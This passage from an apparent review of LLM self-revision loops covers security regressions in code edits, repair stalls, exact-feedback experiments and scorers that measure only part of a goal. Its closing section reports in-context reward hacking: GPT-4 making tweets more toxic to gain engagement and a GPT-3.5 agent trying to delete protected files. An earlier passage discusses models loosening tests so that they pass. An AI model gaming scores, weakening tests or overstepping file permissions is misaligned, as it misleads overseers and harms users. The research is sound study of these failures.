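Static analysis catches only part of the damage. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user asked the model to simplify some database code, and the model deleted a function called `validate_user_input`. The queries still kept user input separate from commands, so two static analysers found no new vulnerability. But the program had lost a second safeguard, which would matter if a later revision weakened the first. In other examples, a request for speed led the model to discard error messages silently, and a request for an administrator shortcut led it to add a way to bypass the permission checks.

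SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the system that Chen and colleagues propose, tries to protect such code explicitly. Before each revision, it lists the parts of the program that matter for security. These include functions with names such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, permission checks, and any function that stands between user input and a sensitive operation. The editor then writes a revision, which replaces the old draft only if it meets four conditions:

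- The program's tests pass.
- The static analyser finds no increase in serious vulnerabilities.
- The edit stays within a size limit.
- The most important protected parts are still there.

If a revision fails, the system records the reason and tries again. After repeated failures, it keeps the old draft and moves on to the next request.

The researchers compared this system with six alternatives, using GPT-5-Nano, a small model from 2025. To measure security, they used Semgrep to count serious vulnerabilities and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to look for problems outside Semgrep's rules, such as missing defences. Claude was not used to accept or reject revisions.

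| Protection | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities (Semgrep) | Chains with more hidden security problems (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep must find nothing new | 0% | 20.8% |
| Both the tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

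The zeros in the Semgrep column were guaranteed, since those loops rejected any revision that Semgrep flagged as worse. The last column is more informative. Chen and colleagues conclude that a Semgrep check on its own makes hidden problems more common, perhaps because the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and attempts larger changes. The evidence for this is thin, because the percentages fit 96 chains per method, which would mean 20 chains with hidden problems against 12 with no protection, and that difference isn't statistically significant. Adding tests to the Semgrep check also brought the rate back to 12.5%, the same as with no protection. A safer conclusion is that the Semgrep check had no visible effect on the problems that Semgrep can't detect.

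The fall from 12.5% to 2.1% with the full system is less likely to be due to chance. Some of it comes from rejecting revisions, because a rejected revision can't remove anything. The system completed 77% of the requested revisions, compared with 100% without protection. But it still added or deleted about 58,000 lines over the whole experiment, compared with 72,000 for the unprotected loop, so rejected revisions don't explain the whole fall.

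Both rejecting bad edits and telling the editor what to protect mattered. When the researchers gave the editor the list of protected parts only as guidance, 2.5% of chains still ended with more serious vulnerabilities. The written lessons from failed attempts helped in a different way, by raising the share of successful retries from 23% to 53%, which let the system complete more of the requests.

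### How many regressions did the repairs cause?

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* classifies each chain as worse or not worse at the end. Agyekum and Santos (2026) followed individual security checks from one round to the next in *Does Fixing Break Security?*. They studied Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure such as storage, networks and access rights. A tool called Checkov applied security rules to each draft, and the loop passed any errors to the model for repair.

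The study tested two models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large) on 458 tasks using several prompting methods, for a total of 5,968 runs with up to five repair rounds each. The number of regressions depends heavily on how one counts them.

| | Inclusive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 2,639 | 282 |
| Revisions with at least one regression | 24.8% | 5.2% |
| Runs with at least one regression | 13.8% | 3.3% |
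| Regressions later undone | 36.6% | 44.0% |

The two counts differ because one Checkov rule can apply to several resources. Suppose a draft has two encrypted storage buckets and the editor removes the encryption from one. The inclusive count includes this as a regression because the rule passed before the revision and now fails for one bucket. The strict count excludes it because the rule still passes for the other bucket.

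The strict count misses this real loss of encryption, but the inclusive count can record a regression when nothing has changed. This would happen if one bucket was encrypted and the other wasn't, both before and after the revision, because the rule would be among the passes in the first draft and among the failures in the second. The true number of regressions is probably between 282 and 2,639. Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict figure as a conservative estimate and recommend the inclusive one for monitoring real systems.

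The choice of count also changes which method looks safest. Under the inclusive count, Mistral had regressions in 33 to 41% of runs when the prompt included relevant passages from security and Terraform documentation, far more than with any other setup. Under the strict count, the two models together had no regressions in 2,226 runs with documentation, while about 5% of the other runs had at least one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documentation, because the researchers' records don't show which model produced each of the other runs.

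### Repairs that undo one another

More than a third of the inclusive regressions recovered later in the same run, 80% of them in the next round. A rule that stops the loop at the first regression would therefore prevent some recoveries. But the other 1,672 regressions hadn't recovered by the end of their runs.

A check that recovers can also fail again. Agyekum and Santos report that 28.5% of runs had checks that passed, failed and passed again, or failed, passed and failed again. Three rules about access permissions flipped most often. The researchers suggest that the models alternated between versions that each satisfied some of the permission rules but not all. If so, the feedback helped the models meet one criterion after another but never all of them together.

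However, the 28.5% figure is hard to accept as it stands. Any check that flips back and forth must go from passing to failing at least once, yet only 13.8% of runs had a regression, even by the inclusive count. The 28.5% must include something else, perhaps flips across rounds without usable results or rules that passed for one resource and failed for another. The 967 regressions that were later undone are better evidence that checks change in both directions, though they don't show how often checks kept changing.

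Models can also exchange one kind of error for another. Security regressions appeared in 28.1% of revisions that turned invalid Terraform code into valid code, compared with 23.3% of revisions to code that was already valid. The models may have given up security settings to fix the syntax, but the difference wasn't significant under the strict count after correction for the number of tests.

Revisions with a regression were larger, changing 140 lines on average compared with 54 for other revisions. An automated classifier attributed 79% of the inclusive cases to restructuring, in which the editor added, removed or renamed whole resources and lost some of their settings. That figure may be too high because the classifier checked for restructuring first, and nobody checked its results by hand.

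Despite these losses, the average share of passing checks rose from 73.2% in the first drafts to 83.4% after four rounds. It fell to 82.6% after the fifth, but runs that passed every check had already stopped, which left harder tasks in the average. Earlier studies of infrastructure code reported only the best result so far, which can't show regressions because it never goes down.

### New requests on top of old code

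A programmer seldom asks a model to repair the same program against the same rules for ten rounds. Usually, the requirements grow as the work continues. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, tested this with 542 short Python tasks and six models. After writing an initial solution, each model received the same seven further requests:

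1. Validate the input.
2. Accept numbers written as text.
3. Store earlier results for reuse.
4. Extend the program's functions.
5. Turn the program into a class.
6. Record calls and errors.
7. Make the algorithm faster.

After each turn, the researchers ran the tests from the original task. GPT-4o passed 90.2% of them at the start and 72.4% at the end. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 76.1% to 31.6%. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks ended with fewer passing tests than they began with. Qwen3-32B declined unevenly, falling from 72.7% to 49.5% in the first two revisions, then recovering to 66.5% before declining again.

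For five of the six models, the largest drop came with input validation or the request to accept numbers as text. Both are sensible improvements, but a new check can reject input that the original task allows. For example, if a function should return zero for an empty list, a check that rejects empty lists breaks it. Four researchers classified 384 failures and found such excessive checking in 28.6% of them. In another 26.6%, new logic contradicted the old. In only 21.1%, the code left out all or part of an earlier requirement.

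In the security studies, GPT-4o deleted checks to make code simpler or faster, while the models in this experiment added checks that broke working behaviour. Telling a model to preserve all validation would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Reminders and rollbacks

If models mainly forget earlier requirements, a reminder should solve much of the problem. Ma and colleagues tested this by adding a summary of all earlier requests to each new one. They also tested a rollback rule for revisions that passed fewer of the original tests than the previous draft. The model received the last passing draft and the number of failed tests, then had one more attempt. The script kept this second attempt if it passed at least as many tests as the first.

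| Model | Method | Tests passed at the start | Tests passed at the end | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No protection | 87.6% | 75.8% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reminder | 91.2% | 80.1% | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rollback | 91.1% | 87.9% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Both | 90.5% | 87.0% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No protection | 76.1% | 31.6% | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reminder | 76.1% | 35.8% | 40.3 |
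| Llama 3.1 8B | Rollback | 76.1% | 47.3% | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 76.1% | 42.3% | 33.8 |

Rollback reduced the loss much more than reminders did. For DeepSeek-V3, reminders reduced the loss by only 0.7 points. The run with reminders finished 4.3 points higher, but it had also started 3.6 points higher. That early lead came from random variation in the model's answers, since none of the methods applied to the first turn. Adding reminders to rollback brought no further gain for either model.

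The tests behind these results cover only the original task, with adjustments to how they call the program after it becomes a class. No test checks whether the program validates its input correctly, stores earlier results or records errors. A model that turned the program into a class when asked but ignored the other six requests could therefore keep a perfect score. A model given a second chance after a rollback could also pass more tests by carrying out less of the new request. The experiment is good evidence that rollback protects old behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often the program meets both old and new requirements.

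The rollback rule also uses the same tests as the final score, while the reminder includes no direct information about that score. A company with incomplete tests would probably benefit less from the rule.

### When repeated repair works

Some studies find consistent gains from revision. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models two standard collections of short Python problems. If a program failed its tests, the model received the problem, its code and the error message, and tried again, for up to five attempts in total.

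Every model solved more problems with repair, gaining 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on the 164 problems in HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on 257 problems from MBPP. Even Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.1% to 76.8% on HumanEval. Most of the gain came in the first two repairs. Models fixed about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of cases in which the program ran and gave a wrong answer.

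The same small Llama model improved in Arimbur's experiment but lost more than half of its original score in the one by Ma and colleagues, even though the tasks came from versions of the same two collections. The main difference is the goal, which stays fixed in Arimbur's experiment. The feedback there comes from the tests that define success, and the loop stops as soon as a program passes, so no later revision can damage a correct solution. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the model has to keep editing a program that already works.

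Arimbur's measure also can't fall, because it counts the problems that a model has solved in any round so far. It can show how much repair helps, but not how much it harms. The tests that provide the feedback also determine the final score, and an error message from a failed test may reveal the expected answer, which the model didn't have on its first attempt. Some repairs were simpler than they sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest gain on HumanEval partly because long passages of reasoning in its first answers interfered with extracting the code.

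A few rounds of repair are clearly useful when a user has good tests and wants a program to pass them. But when the tests are incomplete, the pass rate can greatly overstate success. Ho and colleagues reported 107 passing patches but only 39 correct ones.

Passing the tests is even less informative if the model revising the code can also change them. It could make a failing test pass by altering the expected answer, deleting a check or accepting a wider range of results, which would raise the pass rate without improving the program. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and Arimbur, the researchers supplied the tests and the models revised only the code, so the results don't show how often models loosen tests when they can. Coding agents that can edit a whole project can often change its tests, so a developer needs at least some tests that the agent can't modify.

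### Older and newer models

Many of the largest losses come from older or smaller models. The results of Shukla and colleagues, the 43.7% figure in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* and the 59 failures in the repair study all come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Agyekum and Santos used models available in December 2024. In the experiment with successive requests, the smallest model lost by far the most.

Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with three other models. After ten rounds, the share of chains with more serious vulnerabilities was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures can't be compared directly with the 43.7% for GPT-4o, which includes vulnerabilities of every severity, so the size of any improvement is unknown. On average, the number of serious vulnerabilities hardly changed for Claude and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

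The newer models still had trouble with reliability. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the programs for faults such as unfinished functions and resources that the code never releases. It found more of these after ten rounds in 42.5% of GPT-5-Nano's chains. The overall figures for the other two models don't match their breakdowns by language, task or both, but every figure in those breakdowns is above 40%. But GPT-5-Nano's average number of faults per program fell slightly, because the faults removed in some chains outnumbered those added in others.

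None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. Current coding agents also work under different conditions from those in the repair study, where GPT-4o often saw only the faulty function. In twelve of its 59 failures, GPT-4o needed information from elsewhere, such as the name of an existing class or the project's Java version. An agent that can open other files could find much of this information. That access would help less with the early exit in the ZIP library, where GPT-4o already had a description of the change and still removed the protection.

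## Why can revision stall when the feedback is correct?

A revision loop can also fail without breaking anything, when the draft stops improving even though the critic keeps reporting a real fault. Sometimes the feedback is true but doesn't contain enough information to lead the editor out of a wrong solution. For example, even a better editor may be unable to work out the cause of a bug from one failed test. In other cases the feedback is sufficient but the editor can't carry it out. If the editor can't cut exactly twelve words from a text, a better critic won't help. A developer therefore has to know which problem has occurred before trying to fix it.

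*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a study of AI agents, gives three conditions for feedback to lead to a repair. The model has to see the failure, the feedback has to point to a permitted fix, and the model has to be able to make that fix locally, without starting over.

### How much information does a stuck program need?

Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, varied the information in the feedback while an editor tried to repair two real bugs from Python projects. One was in `naturalsize`, a function that writes a number of bytes as a readable size. It didn't move up to the next unit at the right point, the kind of fault that produces "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB". The other was in pathspec, a library that interprets Git's patterns for files to ignore. Git drops a space at the end of a pattern unless a backslash precedes it, and pathspec mishandled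 the backslash case.

A language model made five attempts to fix each bug, revising its own code for ten rounds per attempt without seeing the hidden tests. Every time, it settled on a program that ran but failed most of those tests. The researchers then continued the revision from each stuck draft with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Share of hidden tests passed, `naturalsize` | Share of hidden tests passed, pathspec |
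|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.400 |
| Generic advice | 0.143 | 0.400 |
| Feedback that didn't match the problem | 0.137 | 0.400 |
| Error report | 0.469 | 0.520 |
| Diagnosis of the root cause | Not tested | 1.000 |

Generic advice changed the code substantially without repairing anything, so a developer who watched only the amount of change might have thought the loop was working. Error reports clearly helped with `naturalsize`, although more than half of the tests still failed. With pathspec, some revisions based on error reports made the program worse and others repaired it completely. The average gain was 0.120, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.107 to 0.387, which includes zero. The diagnosis led to a complete repair in all five runs.

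The error reports were accurate for both bugs, but an error report describes a symptom, and the editor has to infer the cause. Wrong diagnosis was also the most common reason GPT-4o's repairs failed in the study of 200 Java and Python regressions.

The two bugs aren't representative of bugs in general. Wu, Yu and Yin did exploratory screening for cases where the model got stuck on an incomplete solution, then checked whether targeted feedback made an informative difference. The outcome of the experiment therefore influenced which bugs they reported, which is why they present the results as case studies. The diagnosis also came from outside the revision loop. In ordinary use, the critic would first have to find the cause, which may be as hard as writing the fix.

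### Settling around a fixed point

Wu, Yu and Yin explain the stuck drafts with a model from the theory of dynamical systems. Let $x^*$ be a *fixed point*, a version of the text on which the editor tends to settle, and let $d(x_t, x^*)$ be the distance between the current draft and that version. The model assumes that one round of revision satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(x_{t+1}, x^*) \mid x_t\big] \le \rho\, d(x_t, x^*) + \sigma,$$

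where $\rho$ is a number below 1 and $\sigma$ allows for random variation in what the editor writes. Applying the inequality round after round gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(x_t, x^*)\big] \le \rho^t\, d(x_0, x^*) + \frac{\sigma(1-\rho^t)}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose the first draft is at distance 1, with $\rho = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.03$. The expected distance is then at most 0.43 after one round, 0.20 after two and 0.11 after three, and this bound approaches $\sigma/(1-\rho) = 0.05$. The largest changes come early, and after that the draft only moves within a small region.

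These formulas don't include quality. The editor's habits determine the fixed point, which may be a correct program or one that fails most of its hidden tests. Extra rounds with the same kind of feedback bring the draft closer to the fixed point whether or not it is correct.

New information can help by giving the editor a different fixed point. Let $D$ be the distance between the old fixed point and the new one, $\rho'$ the new rate, $\sigma_{\text{ext}}$ the variation under the new information and $c = \sigma/(1-\rho)$ the radius of the old region. Wu, Yu and Yin prove that the next draft's expected distance from the old fixed point exceeds $c$ if

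$$D > \frac{c\,(1+\rho') + \sigma_{\text{ext}}}{1-\rho'}.$$

With $c = 0.05$, $\rho' = 0.4$ and $\sigma_{\text{ext}} = 0.03$, the threshold is about 0.17, more than three times the radius of the old region. Feedback that shifts the fixed point by less than the threshold may still work, because a random jump can also take the draft out of the region, but under the model it is no longer guaranteed to work.

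A second result gives a minimum. If feedback is to raise the probability of leaving the old region by $\eta$, it has to change the editor's behaviour by a certain amount:

$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{feedback}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{none}}) \ge 2\eta^2.$$

The two $P$s are the probabilities of each possible next draft with and without the feedback, and the KL divergence measures how much they differ. An increase of 60 percentage points requires a divergence of at least 0.72. A comment therefore can't help much if the editor would have written nearly the same thing without it.

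The generic advice showed that a large change in behaviour doesn't necessarily improve a draft. Wu, Yu and Yin therefore multiply how far a draft moves by the rise in its pass rate, counting any fall as zero. By this measure, generic advice scored 0 on both bugs and the diagnosis scored 0.280. The researchers didn't estimate the KL divergence or test whether feedback had changed the editor's underlying behaviour, so the results are consistent with the theory but don't test it directly.

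### Ten rounds of polishing

The clearest example of a draft settling over repeated revisions comes from a task with no bug to fix. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference. In each of ten rounds, the model received the latest version and the same request to improve clarity and style without changing the content.

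The researchers measured each change by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions it required, divided by the length of the longer version. They ran the experiment at the model's default temperature setting and again at temperature 0, which removes most of the variation in its word choices.

| Result over ten rounds | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that went through a round unchanged | 94% | 100% |
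| Average number of rounds before this happened | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Average size of the last change | 0.55% | 0.03% |
| Abstracts unchanged in the last round | 56% | 92% |

At the default temperature, the average size of the changes closely followed the curve

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\, e^{-0.923\,t} + 0.0070.$$

Since $e^{-0.923}$ is about 0.40, each change was about 40% as large as the one before, apart from a small constant remainder. Wu, Yu and Yin use this figure as an estimate of $\rho$.

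A curve with three adjustable parameters can easily match ten averages that fall quickly and then level off, so the fit is not strong evidence. The instructions also told the model to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal, which encourages it to stop making changes. Even if the changes shrink, different first drafts may not lead to the same version. Wu, Yu and Yin suggest testing this by starting from several drafts and measuring whether they become more similar.

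In this experiment, the drafts seem to have stopped changing because they were finished. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts, and ranked the tenth best every time. The average clarity score rose from 4.0 out of 5 for the originals to 4.7 for the first revisions and 5.0 for the tenth, while technical accuracy stayed at 5.0. However, the sample was small and had only one judge, and human experts might have noticed losses that the model missed.

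The stuck programs had also stopped improving, but they were wrong. Wu, Xu and colleagues propose stopping the loop when two successive edits each change less than 2% of the text and change the word count by less than 3%. That would save money on abstracts, but it could stop the loop at a bad program when the draft is code, because you can't tell from the size of an edit whether a draft is finished or stuck.

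Outside feedback can prompt large edits to a draft that has stopped changing much. In another test with abstracts, Wu, Yu and Yin recorded a jump in edit size in 93% of cases after targeted feedback, 71% after mismatched feedback, 38% after generic feedback and 7% without feedback. After targeted feedback, the edits shrank again as the text settled into a new version. In a related comparison, nearly all the useful improvement came from targeted feedback, although mismatched feedback also changed the text a lot.

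### Does the model resist the feedback, or lack information?

*Feedback Friction*, the 2025 study in which models had ten attempts to correct their answers, looked for failures by the model doing the revising. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also varied how much information the feedback gave. On 2024 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% accuracy when GPT-4.1 mini explained each error, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. More information also helped on the other tasks.

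Resistance accounted for 63% to 100% of the remaining errors in two versions of Claude 3.7, depending on the task and the version. The 100% figures include AIME, where few problems remained. A model classified the errors, and human labels agreed with its labels in 96% of the cases checked.

The researchers tried to reduce the model's resistance to feedback by making its answers more random in each round, but this had little effect. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, though accuracy still fell short of what full use of the feedback would have allowed. The researchers couldn't explain the resistance by the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't explain it either.

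One of their examples shows how hard it is to separate resistance to feedback from missing information. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It chose wheat and cited the work of Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding varieties. The feedback told the model to look for an earlier crop but gave no fact that would identify one, and the model chose wheat again.

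Jiang, Zhang and colleagues count the model keeping its answer as resistance, but many histories do begin the Green Revolution with Borlaug's wheat, so there was good reason to keep it. The feedback also could not reveal the correct option, which limited how much it could explain. A cleaner test would use feedback that is complete and certainly true.

### Every fault reported exactly

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ran such a test by replacing the critic with a program. Nineteen models wrote short texts under three kinds of constraint, with 480 tasks of each kind:

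- Exact length: the text has an exact number of words and includes a few required words or phrases.
- Lexical: certain words appear, often at a given position or at the end of a given sentence.
- Compositional: the text has a set number of sentences and either avoids certain words or keeps each sentence within a length limit.

After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation. For an exact-length task, it gave the current word count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and any required words still missing. The model could revise up to eight times, and the loop stopped once a draft met every constraint. The same rules produced the feedback and decided success, so false or incomplete feedback couldn't have caused a failure. The tasks were also possible, because the lexical and compositional ones came with human solutions and the target lengths came from human texts.

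The table gives joint success, with all constraints met in the same draft, for eight of the models.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Average of final results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
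| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

On exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met the constraints in 5% of its first drafts, 63% after two revisions and 96% after four. Qwen3 14B began at 2% and gained little, although it received equally exact feedback.

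Differences between the first drafts don't explain this gap. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. Model size doesn't reliably predict success either, since Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly higher average than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

### Over-correction, under-correction and no correction

Word counts make it possible to compare the change that the feedback requests with the change that the editor makes. Suppose a text is 16 words too long, and the editor always changes the length by $\beta$ times the requested amount. If $d_t$ is the error after $t$ rounds, then

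$$d_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,d_t.$$

| Editor's response | $\beta$ | Error at the start and after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No change in length | 0 | 16, 16, 16, 16 |
| Under-correction | 0.5 | 16, 8, 4, 2 |
| Exact correction | 1 | 16, 0 |
| Over-correction | 1.5 | 16, −8, 4, −2 |
| Severe over-correction | 2.5 | 16, −24, 36, −54 |

The feedback is exact in every row. An editor that moderately under-corrects or over-corrects the length still succeeds, but later. One that severely over-corrects makes the error grow, and one that doesn't change the length never gets closer.

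Real models don't have a single value of $\beta$. Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same texts and asked for changes ranging from 50 words fewer to 50 words more. Qwen3 32B sometimes removed too many words when asked to shorten a text, yet added too few when asked to lengthen it. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for requests between removing 10 words and adding 20.

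Small errors in an edit mattered less than making no edit. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, but in 21% of cases it made the error larger, usually by overshooting. For example, an editor asked to remove two words might remove five. Qwen3 8B made the error larger in only 14% of cases, but it left the word count unchanged in 50%. In the full exact-length test, Llama succeeded on 79.4% of tasks and Qwen3 8B on 9.6%. Overshooting at least produces a new error to correct in the next round, which probably explains part of the difference.

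Qwen3 8B seems to take in the feedback even when it fails to follow it. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads the prompt, could tell whether the text was too long or too short in 88% of cases, yet the model edited in the right direction only 47% of the time. The information was therefore present inside the model, but the classifier can't show whether the model uses it when it writes.

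Prompt format also affected how well a model followed feedback. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 79.0% of exact-length tasks with its usual chat format and 47.7% with plain text. A developer whose editing model stalls should therefore check the format before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

### The same draft again

When a loop failed, the editor had usually repeated an earlier draft exactly. This happened in 85% of the failed exact-length runs, 79% of the lexical ones and 90% of the compositional ones. In about half or more of the failures of each kind, the last three drafts were identical. Other failed runs alternated between two, three or four versions. The twelve models that the researchers ran locally always chose the most likely next word, which makes exact repeats more likely.

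Among exact-length runs that hadn't succeeded after four revisions, those with more repeats were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the remaining error. This could be because repetition keeps the editor from improving, or because editors repeat themselves on tasks they can't do.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the conversation history kept the editor stuck by deleting the earlier drafts and feedback, leaving only the task, the current draft and its violations. On exact-length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to write a new draft in the next round, but final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the chance of a new draft rose by 49 points and final success rose from 3.3% to 8.3%.

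The effect was less consistent on lexical and compositional tasks. Across nine combinations of model and task, deleting the history changed the chance of a new draft by between −61 and +36 points. Final success changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of the nine, and the ninth had only 11 cases. As with generic advice on the stuck programs, it was much easier to get the editor to write something different than something correct.

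More rounds of revision didn't solve the problem either. The researchers continued 144 failed runs of six models for up to 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 ended because the conversation had grown too long for the model, and the remaining 113 failed.

### Near-perfect editors and inexact goals

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 narrow the claim in the paper's title. With eight revisions, both models met the constraints at least about 99% of the time on all three kinds of task. Exact feedback was nearly enough for these two, so the other models' failures look like limits of those models rather than of revision in general.

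*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* reports similar evidence for agents. The researchers traced Qwen3.5-9B's failures on 267 tasks from one benchmark to the model's limited ability. Switching to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score on those tasks from 0 to 65.5, while three other kinds of change to the system raised it to an average of only 1.0.

A stronger editor may also need less information. It might work out the cause of the pathspec bug from an error report alone. *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* doesn't name the model that revised the code, so its results don't indicate how much information a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol would need. A developer whose loop has stalled can separate the two causes by trying a stronger editor with the same draft and feedback, then giving the original editor a fuller diagnosis.

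Near-perfect scores on word counts are much weaker evidence about performance on goals that nobody can check exactly. "Remove 12 words" specifies what to change, in which direction and by how much, and the editor can tell from the next report whether it succeeded. Success at "Make this explanation clear to a beginner" can't be measured this way. A critic can name a confusing sentence but can't prove that it has found every fault, and two careful readers may disagree about whether the new version is better. Jiang, Liu and colleagues exclude subjective goals and incomplete feedback from their conclusions.

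Even the researchers' exact-length tasks don't check most of the writing. A text passes if it has the right number of words and contains the required ones, whether or not it still makes sense. Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell from 88% to 85% when the text also had to keep all the names and other entities the researchers tracked. It fell to 42% when a classifier's score for contradictions between neighbouring sentences wasn't allowed to rise. Even a tiny rise counts as a failure, so the 42% figure doesn't mean that half of the texts contradicted themselves. But it does show that a success rate can depend heavily on which qualities it measures. The researchers reported this check for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3.7 Plus but not for the two strongest models.

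## What happens when the scorer sees only part of the goal?

If a scorer only counts words, nothing steers the critic's feedback toward text that makes sense, and the acceptance rule won't reject a revision for being incoherent. The loop can then reach a perfect score while the text gets worse for its reader. This can happen even if the feedback is true in every round, because it is aimed at the score, which measures only part of what the user wants.

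### Measured and unmeasured parts

Let $m(x)$ be the part of the overall goal that the scorer should measure, $u(x)$ the part that it leaves out, and $e(x)$ the scorer's error. Then

$$J(x) = m(x) + u(x), \qquad S(x) = m(x) + e(x).$$

A revision changes the goal by $\Delta m + \Delta u$ and the score by $\Delta m + \Delta e$. The scorer is *incomplete* if it leaves out something the user cares about, and *inaccurate* if it measures something incorrectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a similar distinction.

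Suppose the company with the refund prompt scores replies only for completeness, and does so without error. Customers also care whether they can understand the reply. In each round, the critic correctly names a missing condition and the editor adds it.

| Round | Completeness (measured) | Clarity (unmeasured) | Overall goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 1 | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 34 | 104 |
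| 3 | 75 | 28 | 103 |
| 4 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| 5 | 78 | 10 | 88 |

The score rises in every round, but performance on the overall goal improves for only two rounds and then falls, because each new condition improves completeness less and reduces clarity more than the one before. After five rounds, the prompt serves customers worse than the first draft did.

Validated acceptance would keep all five revisions, and it would also reject a good edit. For example, removing the minor conditions might lower completeness from 78 to 76 and raise clarity from 10 to 30. The score would fall by 2 points even though the goal would rise by 18.

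An omission does no harm if the revisions don't affect the omitted part. If clarity had stayed at 40, every gain in completeness would have been a gain for the customer. (Adding the two parts also assumes that customers would trade one for the other. If a reply has to be both complete and clear, a gain in completeness can't make up for lost clarity.)

### Side effects that the score leaves out

Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues studied this problem in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose, and "in-context" means it happens during use, without any training. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the results. When GPT-4 revised tweets to get more engagement, the tweets became more toxic. A GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its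 task.

The tweet scorer was incomplete. An offensive tweet may attract more replies, so a score can measure engagement accurately and still leave out the harm. This evidence is limited, though, because the reactions came from simulated people.

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task with four models. They checked whether toxicity tended to rise over each series of revisions, first without protection and then with LCO, their own method. LCO prompts the model to list risks the user didn't mention, then generates several tweets and uses a toxicity classifier to help choose among them.

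| Model | Series with rising toxicity, no protection | Series with rising toxicity, LCO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 52.6% |

If toxicity varied at random, it would rise in about half of the series. The GPT-3.5 figure is therefore close to chance, although a separate test found a significant upward trend. The effect is much clearer for the other three models. With LCO, toxicity rises in about half of the series or fewer for all four models, as expected, because LCO adds the missing criterion to the selection. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

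A similar side effect appeared in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which trained a model to earn "Love" reactions. Messages that received them often included a friendly goodbye. When the training put the most weight on reactions, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some replies repeated the word. The training changed the model's parameters, so the result shows the same problem with a score but not the effect of repeated revision.

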